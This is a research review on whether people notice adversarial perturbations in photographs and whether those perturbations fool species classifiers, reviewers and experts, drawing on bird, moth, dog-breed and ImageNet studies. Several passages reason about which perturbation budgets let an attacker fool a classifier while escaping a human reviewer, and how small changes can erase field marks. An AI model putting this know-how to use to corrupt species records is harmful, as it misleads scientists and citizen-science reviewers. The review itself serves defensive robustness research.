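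Reviewers could avoid most false alarms by flagging only the most obvious cases, but they would then miss most attacks. With a d′ of 1.7, a reviewer who lowers the false alarm rate from 20% to 1% catches only 26% of the images perturbed at 8/255. If 1 image in 1,000 is perturbed, 2.5% of this reviewer's flags are correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 7.4%, but the reviewer then catches only 8% of the perturbed images.

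Nobody knows how common adversarially perturbed photographs are in species records. The nearest figure is for AI-altered images, which iNaturalist has flagged at a rate of about 2 per million. The false alarm rate may also be higher in practice than in a survey, because suspicious viewers could mistake the sensor noise, heavy sharpening and compression blocks in ordinary photographs for a perturbation.

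People also detect a smaller share of attacks when attacks are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated luggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. A reviewer who has checked thousands of normal photographs might therefore miss many perturbations that survey participants, who saw perturbed images constantly, would have caught.

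### The size that fools a classifier and the size that people notice

An ordinary bird classifier fails on perturbations much smaller than those people notice. A perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough to change almost all of the ResNet-50's correct predictions, and survey participants almost always missed perturbations of this size.

Adversarial training narrows this gap. Combining the attack results with the survey gives a rough estimate of how often an attack would both change a correct label and go unnoticed by someone looking for it. This assumes that perturbations against a robust classifier are as visible as those in the survey, and that people notice successful and failed attacks equally often. Redgrave and Czajka give no exact rate for 2/255, but their wording implies that people missed the perturbation in more than half of those images.

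| Budget | Perturbed images that people missed | Wrong label and unnoticed, ordinary ResNet-50 | Wrong label and unnoticed, after friendly adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Nearly all | Nearly 100% | At most 17% |
| 2/255 | Probably more than half | 50% to 100% | 17% to 34% |
| 4/255 | Less than half | Under 50% | Under 31% |
| 8/255 | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 18% |

Against the ordinary classifier, the attacker should use the smallest budget, because it fools the classifier almost every time and the perturbation is almost invisible. Against the robust classifier, a medium budget is probably best, but no budget lets the attacker fool the classifier and escape a watchful person's notice much more than a third of the time. A less watchful person would provide less protection. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker can use a budget of 8/255 and change 89% of the robust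 classifier's correct labels.

These comparisons assume that the classifier receives exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. Many attackers can't rely on this, because JPEG compression often undoes small perturbations. Attackers who have no copy of the classifier also need larger perturbations. The dog-breed study used a budget of 16/255 and the transfer tests on bird classifiers used 10/255, both above the largest budget in the bird survey.

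An outsider who attacks an identification app may therefore need a perturbation that most people would notice if they looked for it. This is less certain if the attacker designs the perturbation to withstand compression, or smooths it into a coarser pattern that may be harder to notice than fine speckle.

### Are small perturbations the greater risk?

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones, particularly when a human operator works with the classifier. They reason that an operator can recover and learn from a mistake whose cause is clear, but not from an unexplained one. They think even untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255, so they suggest that perturbations of this size may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks.

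Their argument is strongest when an attacker has a copy of the classifier and can supply files that nobody compresses, for example by tampering with a research archive of lossless images. An ordinary classifier then has no defence against a change of 1/255, and a person checking the photograph would almost certainly not see it. In that case, robust accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255 matters more than at 8/255, because the classifier is the only safeguard.

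The argument is weaker for large perturbations. The survey shows that people who have been warned can pick out most images perturbed at 8/255 when such images are common, but not that an operator would identify an attack as the cause of a particular wrong label. The operator might blame the speckle on a poor camera, and would usually be right if attacks are rare. With a 10% false alarm rate and one attack per 1,000 images, an operator who investigated every suspicious photograph would examine about 126 for each real attack found.

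Large perturbations also have advantages for the attacker that the survey could not measure. They are more likely to survive compression, transfer better to unknown classifiers, and still fool robust ones. Many camera-trap pictures may never reach a human reviewer, so it would not matter whether a perturbation in them was visible. Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, argues more generally that imperceptibility is too narrow a standard for real threats, since an attacker can also fool a classifier with obvious changes that leave the subject recognisable. A bird photograph with a visible filter may not alarm anyone, because people post such photographs every day.

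## Why do other visibility studies give such different detection rates?

In tests on general images, people have flagged from 27% to almost 90% of the perturbed ones. The attacks left different patterns in the images, and some groups of viewers were much more willing than others to call an image altered. The tests also differed in how they showed the images and what they asked viewers.

### Why 42% and 88% are closer than they look

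*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tested an attack called M-Attack-V2, and viewers caught only 27.4% of the images perturbed at 8/255 and only 42% at 16/255. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. They flagged more than 80% of the images from P2FA and GI-FGSM, two attacks that change pixel values directly, as PGD does, but only 43% of the images from DiffAttack, which makes its changes with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

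The table adds the false alarm rates and an approximate d′, which measures sensitivity separately from readiness to flag.

| Attack | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.6 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.2 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.2 |

People flagged M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 and DiffAttack about equally often, but they were much better at telling the M-Attack-V2 images from clean ones. They caught only 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images because they were very cautious, flagging only 22% of all the images they saw when half were perturbed. If they had flagged 8.5% of the clean images, as the DiffAttack group did, the same d′ would have given a detection rate of about 68%, much closer to the rates for P2FA and GI-FGSM.

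The difference in caution may be partly due to the share of altered images, which was one half in the M-Attack-V2 test and four fifths in the other. How hard the altered images are to spot also matters. M-Attack-V2's viewers flagged 2% of clean images when the perturbed ones had a budget of 16/255, and 6.9% when the perturbations were fainter. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs averaged between 0.9 and 1.0 in four of its experiments, but only 0.59 and 0.72 in the two with the most convincing altered images.

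Shaar and colleagues call their result directional because only eight people took part. They ran the rival attacks at each attack's recommended settings but didn't list the perturbation budgets, so the last three rows of the table can't be matched to a value of ε.

### Four attacks with one budget

A second test in the M-Attack-V2 study shows that the perturbation budget is a poor guide to visibility. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed, although all 40 were. Because each person had to pick half the images, the average detection rate had to be 50%, and the rates for each attack show only which attacks people found more visible.

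| Attack at 16/255 | Average change per value | Share that people picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14/255 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15/255 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 10/255 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 30% |

The L∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value but not how many values reach that limit. AnyAttack changed pixel values nearly twice as much on average as M-Attack did, which probably explains part of the difference in how often people picked their images. But SSA-CWA changed the values slightly more than AnyAttack, and people picked its images much less often, so the arrangement of the changes must matter too. With ten participants, the exact percentages are uncertain.

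A smooth pattern isn't necessarily hard to see. Shaar and colleagues designed an attack, LTA, to make coarse, smooth changes. LTA converts the image into a compact code, alters the code, and converts it back. Viewers flagged 81% of its images, about the same as for GI-FGSM's finer noise.

This comparison isn't quite fair to smooth patterns, because LTA went over its nominal budget of 16/255. It only penalizes larger changes, whereas PGD cuts them off at the budget. LTA's images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of the average squared change) of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. Converting an image to the code and back without any attack already produced a typical change of about 13/255.

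### One picture or two, and what the question is

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tested cAdv, an attack that recolours parts of a photograph. In the study, 598 online workers saw pairs of images, the original beside the recoloured copy, for three seconds per pair and then chose the more realistic image. They chose the recoloured one 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though seeing the original alongside should make a perturbation easier to spot.

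Fazlija and colleagues tested the same attack with single images and got nearly the opposite result. People gave the recoloured images an average of −1.67, close to "definitely modified", and the clean ones 0.92. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Workers in the earlier study had to say which image looked real, not whether the two differed. Someone who sees a red umbrella beside a blue one notices the difference at once but can't tell which is the original.
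- Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, so the attack probably needed stronger recolouring to fool it.
- They also explained common kinds of alteration to participants beforehand, including colour changes in one part of a picture, and let them look for as long as they wanted.
- Workers who click at random choose the altered image half the time, so careless answers make an attack look invisible. Bhattad and colleagues discarded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds but describe no other attention check.

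The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Warning people that some images were altered can't explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because all of them did so, directly or by implication.

### Viewing time and screen

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed each pair of images for five seconds. Participants in the SCOOTER experiments could take as long as they liked, and spent about 6 seconds per image for most attacks and over 8 seconds for the two most convincing. A fixed time limit would have stopped them from looking longer at the difficult cases.

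Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, controlled the viewing conditions most strictly. Eighteen people sat in a room with calibrated lighting, about seven picture heights from the image. At that distance, a picture 299 pixels high spans about 8 degrees of the visual field, or 37 pixels per degree. Speckle that alternates from one pixel to the next then has about 18 cycles per degree. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree and much less sensitive to finer ones. If a viewer at the same distance enlarged the picture to four times its height, the speckle would have fewer than 5 cycles per degree and would be much easier to see.

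None of these studies varied the viewing distance or the zoom, so we don't know how much they affect detection rates. Online studies don't control them. Fazlija and colleagues excluded people on phones and tablets but note that screen resolution still differed between participants.

### Texture hides noise

Göpfert and colleagues tested whether people overlook changes in visually complex parts of a picture. They attacked 80 ImageNet photographs, once with a standard repeated gradient-sign attack and once with the changes confined to complex regions. They measured complexity by how much the grey levels vary around each pixel, which is a lot in foliage and very little on a blank wall.

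Thirty-five people saw each original image beside an exact copy and beside two altered versions, and judged each pair "identical" or "different". One altered version came from a standard attack, and the other confined the changes to textured areas. People judged the textured-area version identical to the original more than half the time, compared with less than half for the standard version. An attack restricted to part of an image generally has to change those pixels more, so larger changes were harder to see when texture surrounded them.

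In Göpfert and colleagues' study, participants called pairs with hidden changes identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people did not perceive the hidden changes as a difference. The changes were harder to see, but some traces remained around sharp edges.

Vision researchers call this effect contrast masking. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) includes a visibility measure based on it, which weights the same change differently depending on what surrounds it.

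### What ε, SSIM and LPIPS measure and miss

The budget ε does not account for texture. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a slight rotation of a picture is almost impossible to see but produces a perturbation with a large norm.

Fezza and colleagues measured how well various formulas predict what people see. They made 360 images by applying six attacks, at five strengths each, to 12 ImageNet photographs. Participants rated how visible or annoying the changes were compared with the original shown alongside. The correlation with these ratings was 0.52 for the L∞ norm, 0.91 for the L2 norm, 0.94 for SSIM and 0.98 for a measure called MAD.

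Fezza and colleagues conclude that perceptual measures should replace norms, which they consider unsuitable. Their results support this for L∞ but much less for L2. When they compared only how each formula ranked the images, L2 did slightly better than SSIM (0.958 against 0.939). The images also ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, so a formula could rank them well without being able to tell barely visible changes from changes slightly too small to see.

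SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two images, x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score is 1 when the two windows are identical.

Suppose noise randomly raises or lowers every brightness value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. SSIM falls to about 0.51 in a patch of smooth sky whose values have a standard deviation of 2, but only to about 0.98 in a patch of streaked plumage with a standard deviation of 40. The noise has the same L∞ and L2 norms in both patches, so SSIM captures some of the masking that the norms miss.

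An image's score is usually the average over all windows, which can hide the effect again. If three quarters of a photograph look like the plumage and one quarter like the sky, the average is about 0.86. A viewer may notice the grainy sky immediately, even though that average suggests a mild change.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained neural network and adds up the differences between their internal features. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared it with people's ability to see seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The best version correlated with visibility at 0.94, and even a version with an untrained network correlated better than L2.

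*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study that followed an earlier one by Sharif and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that no pixel norm fitted human perception, nor did SSIM or the distance between a deep network's features. The two results are compatible because a measure can rise with visibility on average and still have no single cut-off that separates what a person notices from what they miss.

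LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations itself, because it relies on a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images such a metric scores as closer to a third, while people's choice stays the same. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a version designed to resist such changes.

*RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both measures but does not treat either as a test of visibility. A lower LPIPS means less distortion, and identical images score 0.

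| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The LTA images had an LPIPS of 0.23 and an SSIM of 0.74. By both measures, they were less distorted than the 16/255 images here, clearly by SSIM but only barely by LPIPS.

Fazlija and colleagues tested another family of automatic measures, which compare a whole set of altered images with a whole set of real ones. These measures ranked six attacks in nearly the opposite order to people. NCF, a recolouring method whose images people found most obviously altered, scored best. Part of this reversal may be due to sample size, because one of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be higher (worse) for small sets. NCF had fooled the classifier with about 2,700 images, while AdvPP, the attack people found most convincing, had done so with only about 240.

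### What a sound study needs

A study with few participants will often miss a real difference between altered and clean images, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from a non-significant result that an attack is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence of invisibility. They choose a margin in advance, here 0.2 points on the scale from −2 to +2, and must then show that the average ratings of clean and altered images differ by no more than that.

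All six attacks failed, with gaps ranging from 1.1 points for AdvPP to 2.7 for NCF, although earlier papers had described such images as looking natural. The margin of 0.2 reflects how much the average rating of clean images varied between samples of participants. It isn't based on how large a difference matters in practice, so a study of species records could reasonably choose a different margin.

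Fazlija and colleagues also set out how to recruit and screen participants:

- **Sample size:** Fifty people per attack each rate 50 clean and 50 altered images. The researchers drew random groups of 50 from their first three experiments millions of times, and the average ratings hardly changed.
- **Colour vision:** Participants must read five test plates correctly. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people recruited failed, although all had said that they were not colour-blind. Some had probably just not been paying attention.
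- **Understanding:** Participants must find the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs.
- **Attention:** Three badly distorted images and three with written instructions are mixed in with the rest. Anyone who fails two of the six is excluded.

The procedure costs about £215 per attack, and 346 people completed it across the six experiments. It is a limited model of a reviewer's work because half the images were altered, the participants' median age was 29, and they had no other task to do with the pictures.

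### What carries over to species photographs

Some of these studies used ImageNet photographs, which include animals, but none reported results by species. What follows is therefore inference from their general findings.

Bird photos often have smooth backgrounds, such as sky, water or the blur from a long lens. A perturbation that covers the whole picture should be easiest to see in these smooth areas and hardest to see in fine, streaked plumage. Visibility should then depend on the species, since noise would be easier to notice on a white egret than on a sparrow's back. A reviewer trying to name a sparrow looks closely at its plumage, where noise is hardest to see.

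Smooth backgrounds may be one reason people noticed far more perturbations at 8/255 in the bird survey than in the M-Attack-V2 test, although the two studies also used different attacks and designs. Redgrave and Czajka could check this by grouping their 1,000 photographs by the amount of smooth background and comparing the detection rates.

Smooth backgrounds may also cause false alarms, because ordinary camera grain is easiest to see there. A study of species photographs should therefore include unperturbed pictures that were taken at dusk or heavily compressed, not only the tidy images of a standard dataset.

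The closest test on look-alike categories used images of cars. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden triggers, which are patterns an attacker adds to some training images so that the trained classifier gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Twenty people were told what triggers typically look like and had to find the one altered image in each group of five. On images from a collection of 196 car models, they were wrong 79.45% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

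If each person judged all 200 groups, chance would shift this figure by only about one percentage point either way, so the result is good evidence that they could not see the trigger. Cars have large smooth panels, so texture probably isn't the only reason they missed it. But the altered images were AI-generated, and Xiang and colleagues point out that the flaws in generated images make triggers harder to spot. The triggers were also designed to influence training, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to fool a classifier that is already trained. The result therefore doesn't show that people would miss a perturbation of 8/255 in a real photograph of a car, and it is even weaker evidence about a photograph of a bird.

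## Can a small perturbation change which species a person sees?

Someone can notice that a photograph looks altered and still see the same animal. Experiments with everyday categories, such as cats and dogs, show that small perturbations can also shift what people say they see. The shift is usually a few percentage points, but it is much larger when researchers compute the perturbation on a robust model. The closest evidence on species comes from a study in which altered photographs of moths helped people learn the correct names, but the study did not try to make anyone see the wrong species.

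### Cats and dogs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to carry over from networks to people. They computed each one on ten networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a filter that blurred the outer parts of the picture, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to see on a screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flashes of black-and-white noise and chose between two categories.

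Almost any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. This kept its size and texture the same, but it no longer lined up with the animal. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

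In some trials, neither answer offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", at a budget of 40/255, and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted category more than half the time, so the perturbation influenced their choice as well as degrading the image. This bias was significant among quick answers but not among the slowest third.

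Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations generally didn't change the category for people who had unlimited time. In a later test without a time limit, 50 people misnamed 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that a perturbation this large may have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

### Two versions of one picture

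Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they wanted. In three experiments with nearly 1,200 people in total, each person saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category.

One experiment used two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the less distorted version.

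Across the three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time. In the omelette experiment, they did so 52% of the time at the smallest budget. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

When Veerabadran and colleagues had people classify perturbed pictures one at a time, the participants made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255, so they were not seeing cats in omelettes. Because both versions in the paired design show the same object, people can't choose based on the object, and the experiment measures the slight preference that remains.

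Look-alike species might put a reviewer in a similar position. Most of the features visible in a photograph of a sparrow fit several species, so a weak signal could influence the choice more than it does when the options are an elephant and a clock. None of these experiments tested this, and a reviewer normally sees only one version of the photograph.

### Guessing what the network saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a network had given an image. Many of the images were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification are closely related.

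In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (*eLife*, 2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected to how the original study measured agreement. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of people choosing from 48 labels agreed with the network more often than chance. But matching the network on two images out of 48 was enough to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded people would score about 45% on this measure. The average person agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants agreed on half of them.

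People's answers also depended on the wrong options. In a new experiment with four options, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random. This fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when the other three shared the image's obvious features. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano included a table lamp. The species a fine-grained classifier chooses between nearly always share obvious features, so a reviewer probably couldn't tell from traces in the photograph which wrong species it had chosen.

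Even if people guessed the network's answer every time, that would not show that they saw what the network saw. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, the images were handwritten digits perturbed until a network misread them, and people had to choose a digit other than the original. They picked the network's answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance.

### Perturbations computed on robust models

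Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed perturbations on several versions of one network, some with adversarial training and one without. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine kinds of animal.

At an L2 norm of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a robust network, people failed to name the original animal in about 90% of their answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

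An L2 norm of 30 is large for a robustness test. Spread evenly, it changes every pixel value by about 20/255, more than twice the largest budget in the bird survey. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random noise of this size doesn't stop people recognising objects, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They didn't test whether people noticed the alteration. Even 0.8 seconds is also shorter than a reviewer would spend looking at an image.

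The networks probably differ because a robust one ignores many of the faint patterns that an ordinary one relies on. A perturbation that changes the robust network's label must then alter larger features, which people use too. Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys provide some support for this, though they don't show what the monkeys saw (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*). Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive to small perturbations as the recording sites in the brain, while units in robust networks were slightly less sensitive than those sites.

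If this carries over to birds, robust training has a drawback for reviewers. It forces attackers to make larger changes, and those changes may look like plumage. A reviewer could notice an added pale eyebrow and take it for a real field mark.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

A robust classifier doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a test that used 1,008 artificial images. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently label differently. For example, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

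The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and a person's choice could match only one. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. People were not guessing, since the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choices about 50% of the time.

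Comparing people with 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images avoids this constraint. These classifiers matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy didn't match people noticeably better.

These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust classifier can share enough features with human vision to guide an effective perturbation and still draw the line between two categories in a different place than people do. Reznik and colleagues also didn't limit their images to small changes from a real photograph, and their eight categories included an indigo bird and a garbage truck but no pair of look-alike species. An attacker can't use a robust classifier's answer to establish which species a birder will see.

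### Learning four moths from altered photographs

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used perturbations to make categories easier to recognise in *L-WISE*. They first tested 16 familiar kinds of animal, showing each picture for 17 milliseconds. People correctly named 75% of the unaltered pictures and 84% of those perturbed towards the correct category with an L2 norm of 20. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting didn't help, although they changed the pictures more.

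The fine-grained test used photographs of four moth species of the genus *Idaea*. The researchers adversarially trained a network on iNaturalist photographs and then on the four moths. To alter a photograph, they ran the PGD procedure towards the truth, raising the score of the correct species and lowering the average score of the other three:

maximise z(correct species) − average z(other three species), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

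The change was subtle even at the largest budget, an L2 norm of 8. It was clearest in a species with a dark spot on each wing, where the spots became larger.

People with no knowledge of the moths trained on 128 photographs in eight blocks. They saw each photograph for up to ten seconds, chose one of four invented names, and then learned the correct answer. In the full method, the first block used the largest perturbation budget and the photographs that the network classified most easily. The budget halved with each block and the photographs became harder, until the last two blocks used ordinary photographs. Everyone then took a test of 40 unaltered photographs without feedback.

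People who learned this way scored 60%, and the control group, which trained on ordinary photographs, scored 47%. Guessing would give 25%. Talbot and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately:

| Training photographs | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 14.0 minutes |
| Altered, strongest changes first | 58% | 11.8 minutes |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 15.1 minutes |
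| Unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 13.9 minutes |
| Unaltered, mostly easy, in shuffled order | 58% | 12.6 minutes |
| Altered and easiest first (full method) | 60% | 11.1 minutes |

The perturbations by themselves raised accuracy by 11 points. But selecting easier photographs without altering them did equally well in one version, and the full method was not significantly better than either, so the 13-point gain shouldn't be credited to the perturbations alone.

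In the group that saw altered photographs in shuffled order, people chose the correct species more often when the perturbation was larger. The perturbation seems to have affected their choices, but they were still learning, and that stage included no new unaltered photographs for comparison.

The moth experiment helped learners but did not test deception, since nobody saw a photograph perturbed towards the wrong species. An attacker could reverse the formula, and Gaziv and colleagues did the equivalent for everyday animals. The effect on moths might be weaker, because the perturbation would have to work against evidence already in the picture, such as a wing spot, instead of strengthening it. Experienced moth recorders might also use marks that these beginners had not learned.

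Larger changes were not more useful for teaching. In a pilot study on skin lesions, Talbot and colleagues started with perturbations of L2 norm 20, and accuracy dropped suddenly when participants stopped seeing altered images. The researchers suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features that real images lack.

### How much change it takes to alter a field mark

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a perturbation can affect features that people use. Untargeted attacks tend to add a faint negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of its features, while targeted attacks tend to add features of another category.

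Noise normally hides the patterns in adversarial perturbations, so Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations from 270 networks and rescaled the result for display. When people saw only an untargeted perturbation, they picked the original object out of 20 options about 81% of the time. The perturbation therefore contained recognisable features, but this doesn't show that anyone would see them in the photograph at their actual strength.

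Whether a small perturbation can remove a mark depends on the norm. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken a pale wing bar by 8 steps and lighten the feathers around it by 8, which reduces the contrast by 16 steps. A bar that is 77 steps brighter than its surroundings keeps a contrast of 61 and remains obvious, but a bar with a contrast of 16 steps or less can disappear. At 1/255, only a bar with a contrast of 2 steps or less can disappear, and few people could see that bar in the original image.

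An L2 budget allows much larger changes in one place. Suppose the bright bar covers 20 by 4 pixels, or 240 values across three color channels. Lowering each value by 0.3, about 77 steps, removes the bar and has an L2 norm of 0.3 × √240 ≈ 4.6, well within the moth study's budget of 8. The same budget would do little to make a dog look like a truck, so a limit that is small enough for everyday categories may be too large for species.

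### The animal photographed or the animal depicted

Suppose that species A has pale flanks and its close relative B has yellowish ones. An attacker adds a faint yellow wash to a photograph of A, and careful experts now call the bird B. Researchers' definitions give different answers about which label is correct:

| What decides the correct label | Correct label | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| The label of the unaltered photograph | A | Robust accuracy, and the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues |
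| What people see in the altered photograph | B | Research on excessive invariance |
| The animal that was in front of the camera | A | Species records |

Elsayed and colleagues defend using the first definition for their pictures because people with unlimited time still saw the original animal. They add that work aimed at fooling people with no time limit will need a better standard than human visual labelling.

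The second definition comes from work on the opposite error, in which a perturbation changes what a picture shows but the classifier keeps its old label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits and asked 40 people what they saw. On the images where people changed their answer, classifiers that were more robust to ordinary perturbations tended to agree with people less often. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), reported that a robust classifier was right on 38% of such images and an ordinary one on 54%.

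The same conflict could arise for birds at smaller perturbations, because the marks that distinguish species can be much fainter than a pen stroke. If adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore wing bars, that is correct when someone has tampered with the photograph but wrong when the bird never had a wing bar.

The third definition is the relevant one for species records. Elsayed and colleagues compare object recognition with deciding whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer whatever people say. A wild bird's species is closer to the prime number in this respect, because it doesn't depend on how the photograph looks. An expert who sees B won't be helped by looking more closely at the same file, but the original file or a second photograph might help.

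If everyone who identifies a record on iNaturalist sees the same altered file, they may all agree on species B, and the record will be wrong even though none of them misread the image.

This ambiguity also affects how to interpret robust accuracy on species. Tests count every changed label as the classifier's mistake, even when the perturbation has altered a faint mark enough to change an expert's answer. Such cases are probably rare at 1/255 or 2/255 and more likely at 8/255. Researchers could count them by asking experts to name the birds in clean and perturbed photographs without saying which are perturbed. The photographs from Redgrave and Czajka's survey would suit this test.

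## Do reviewers accept the classifier's wrong label on a perturbed image?

In the dog-breed study by Nguyen and colleagues, the most direct test of the question so far, lay reviewers accepted about a third of the wrong breed names that a classifier gave to perturbed photographs. When they also saw similar photographs as an explanation, they accepted about two fifths. The same reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong names on unaltered photographs, so there is no sign that the perturbation made wrong labels more convincing.

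### What the dog reviewers saw

The researchers recruited people online and analysed the answers of 159 who judged photographs of dogs and 161 who judged general ImageNet photographs. Before each question, participants read a short definition of the category that the classifier, a ResNet-34, had predicted, and saw three typical photographs of it. They then saw the photograph to be judged, with the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and answered whether the label was right.

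Each person used one of five displays throughout:

- the confidence score alone
- the score and a GradCAM heatmap, which uses the network's gradients to mark the regions that counted towards the label
- the score and an extremal perturbation (EP) heatmap, which marks the few pixels that give the label the highest score (this has nothing to do with an attack)
- the score and a heatmap of the most prominent object, from a program that ignores the classifier
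- the score and three similar photographs, the closest matches to the image among the training photographs of the named breed

The test set had 450 dog photographs. The classifier had labelled 150 of them correctly and mislabelled 150 unperturbed ones and 150 perturbed ones. Each participant judged 30 photographs drawn at random, without being told which were perturbed, and answered ten check questions.

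### How many wrong labels they rejected

The text of the paper doesn't state how often people rejected the wrong label on a perturbed dog, but its tables contain enough to work it out. About a third of the trials showed perturbed photographs. If N is people's accuracy on unaltered photographs, P their accuracy on perturbed ones and A their accuracy overall, then

A = (2N + P) / 3, so P = 3A − 2N

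People rejected about 68% of the wrong labels on perturbed photographs with the confidence score alone (A = 61.71%, N = 58.33%) and about 58% with similar photographs (A = 57.20%, N = 56.73%). These rejection rates equal P because every label on a perturbed photograph was wrong. The same calculation for similar photographs on ImageNet gives 75.06%, and the published figure is 75.07%.

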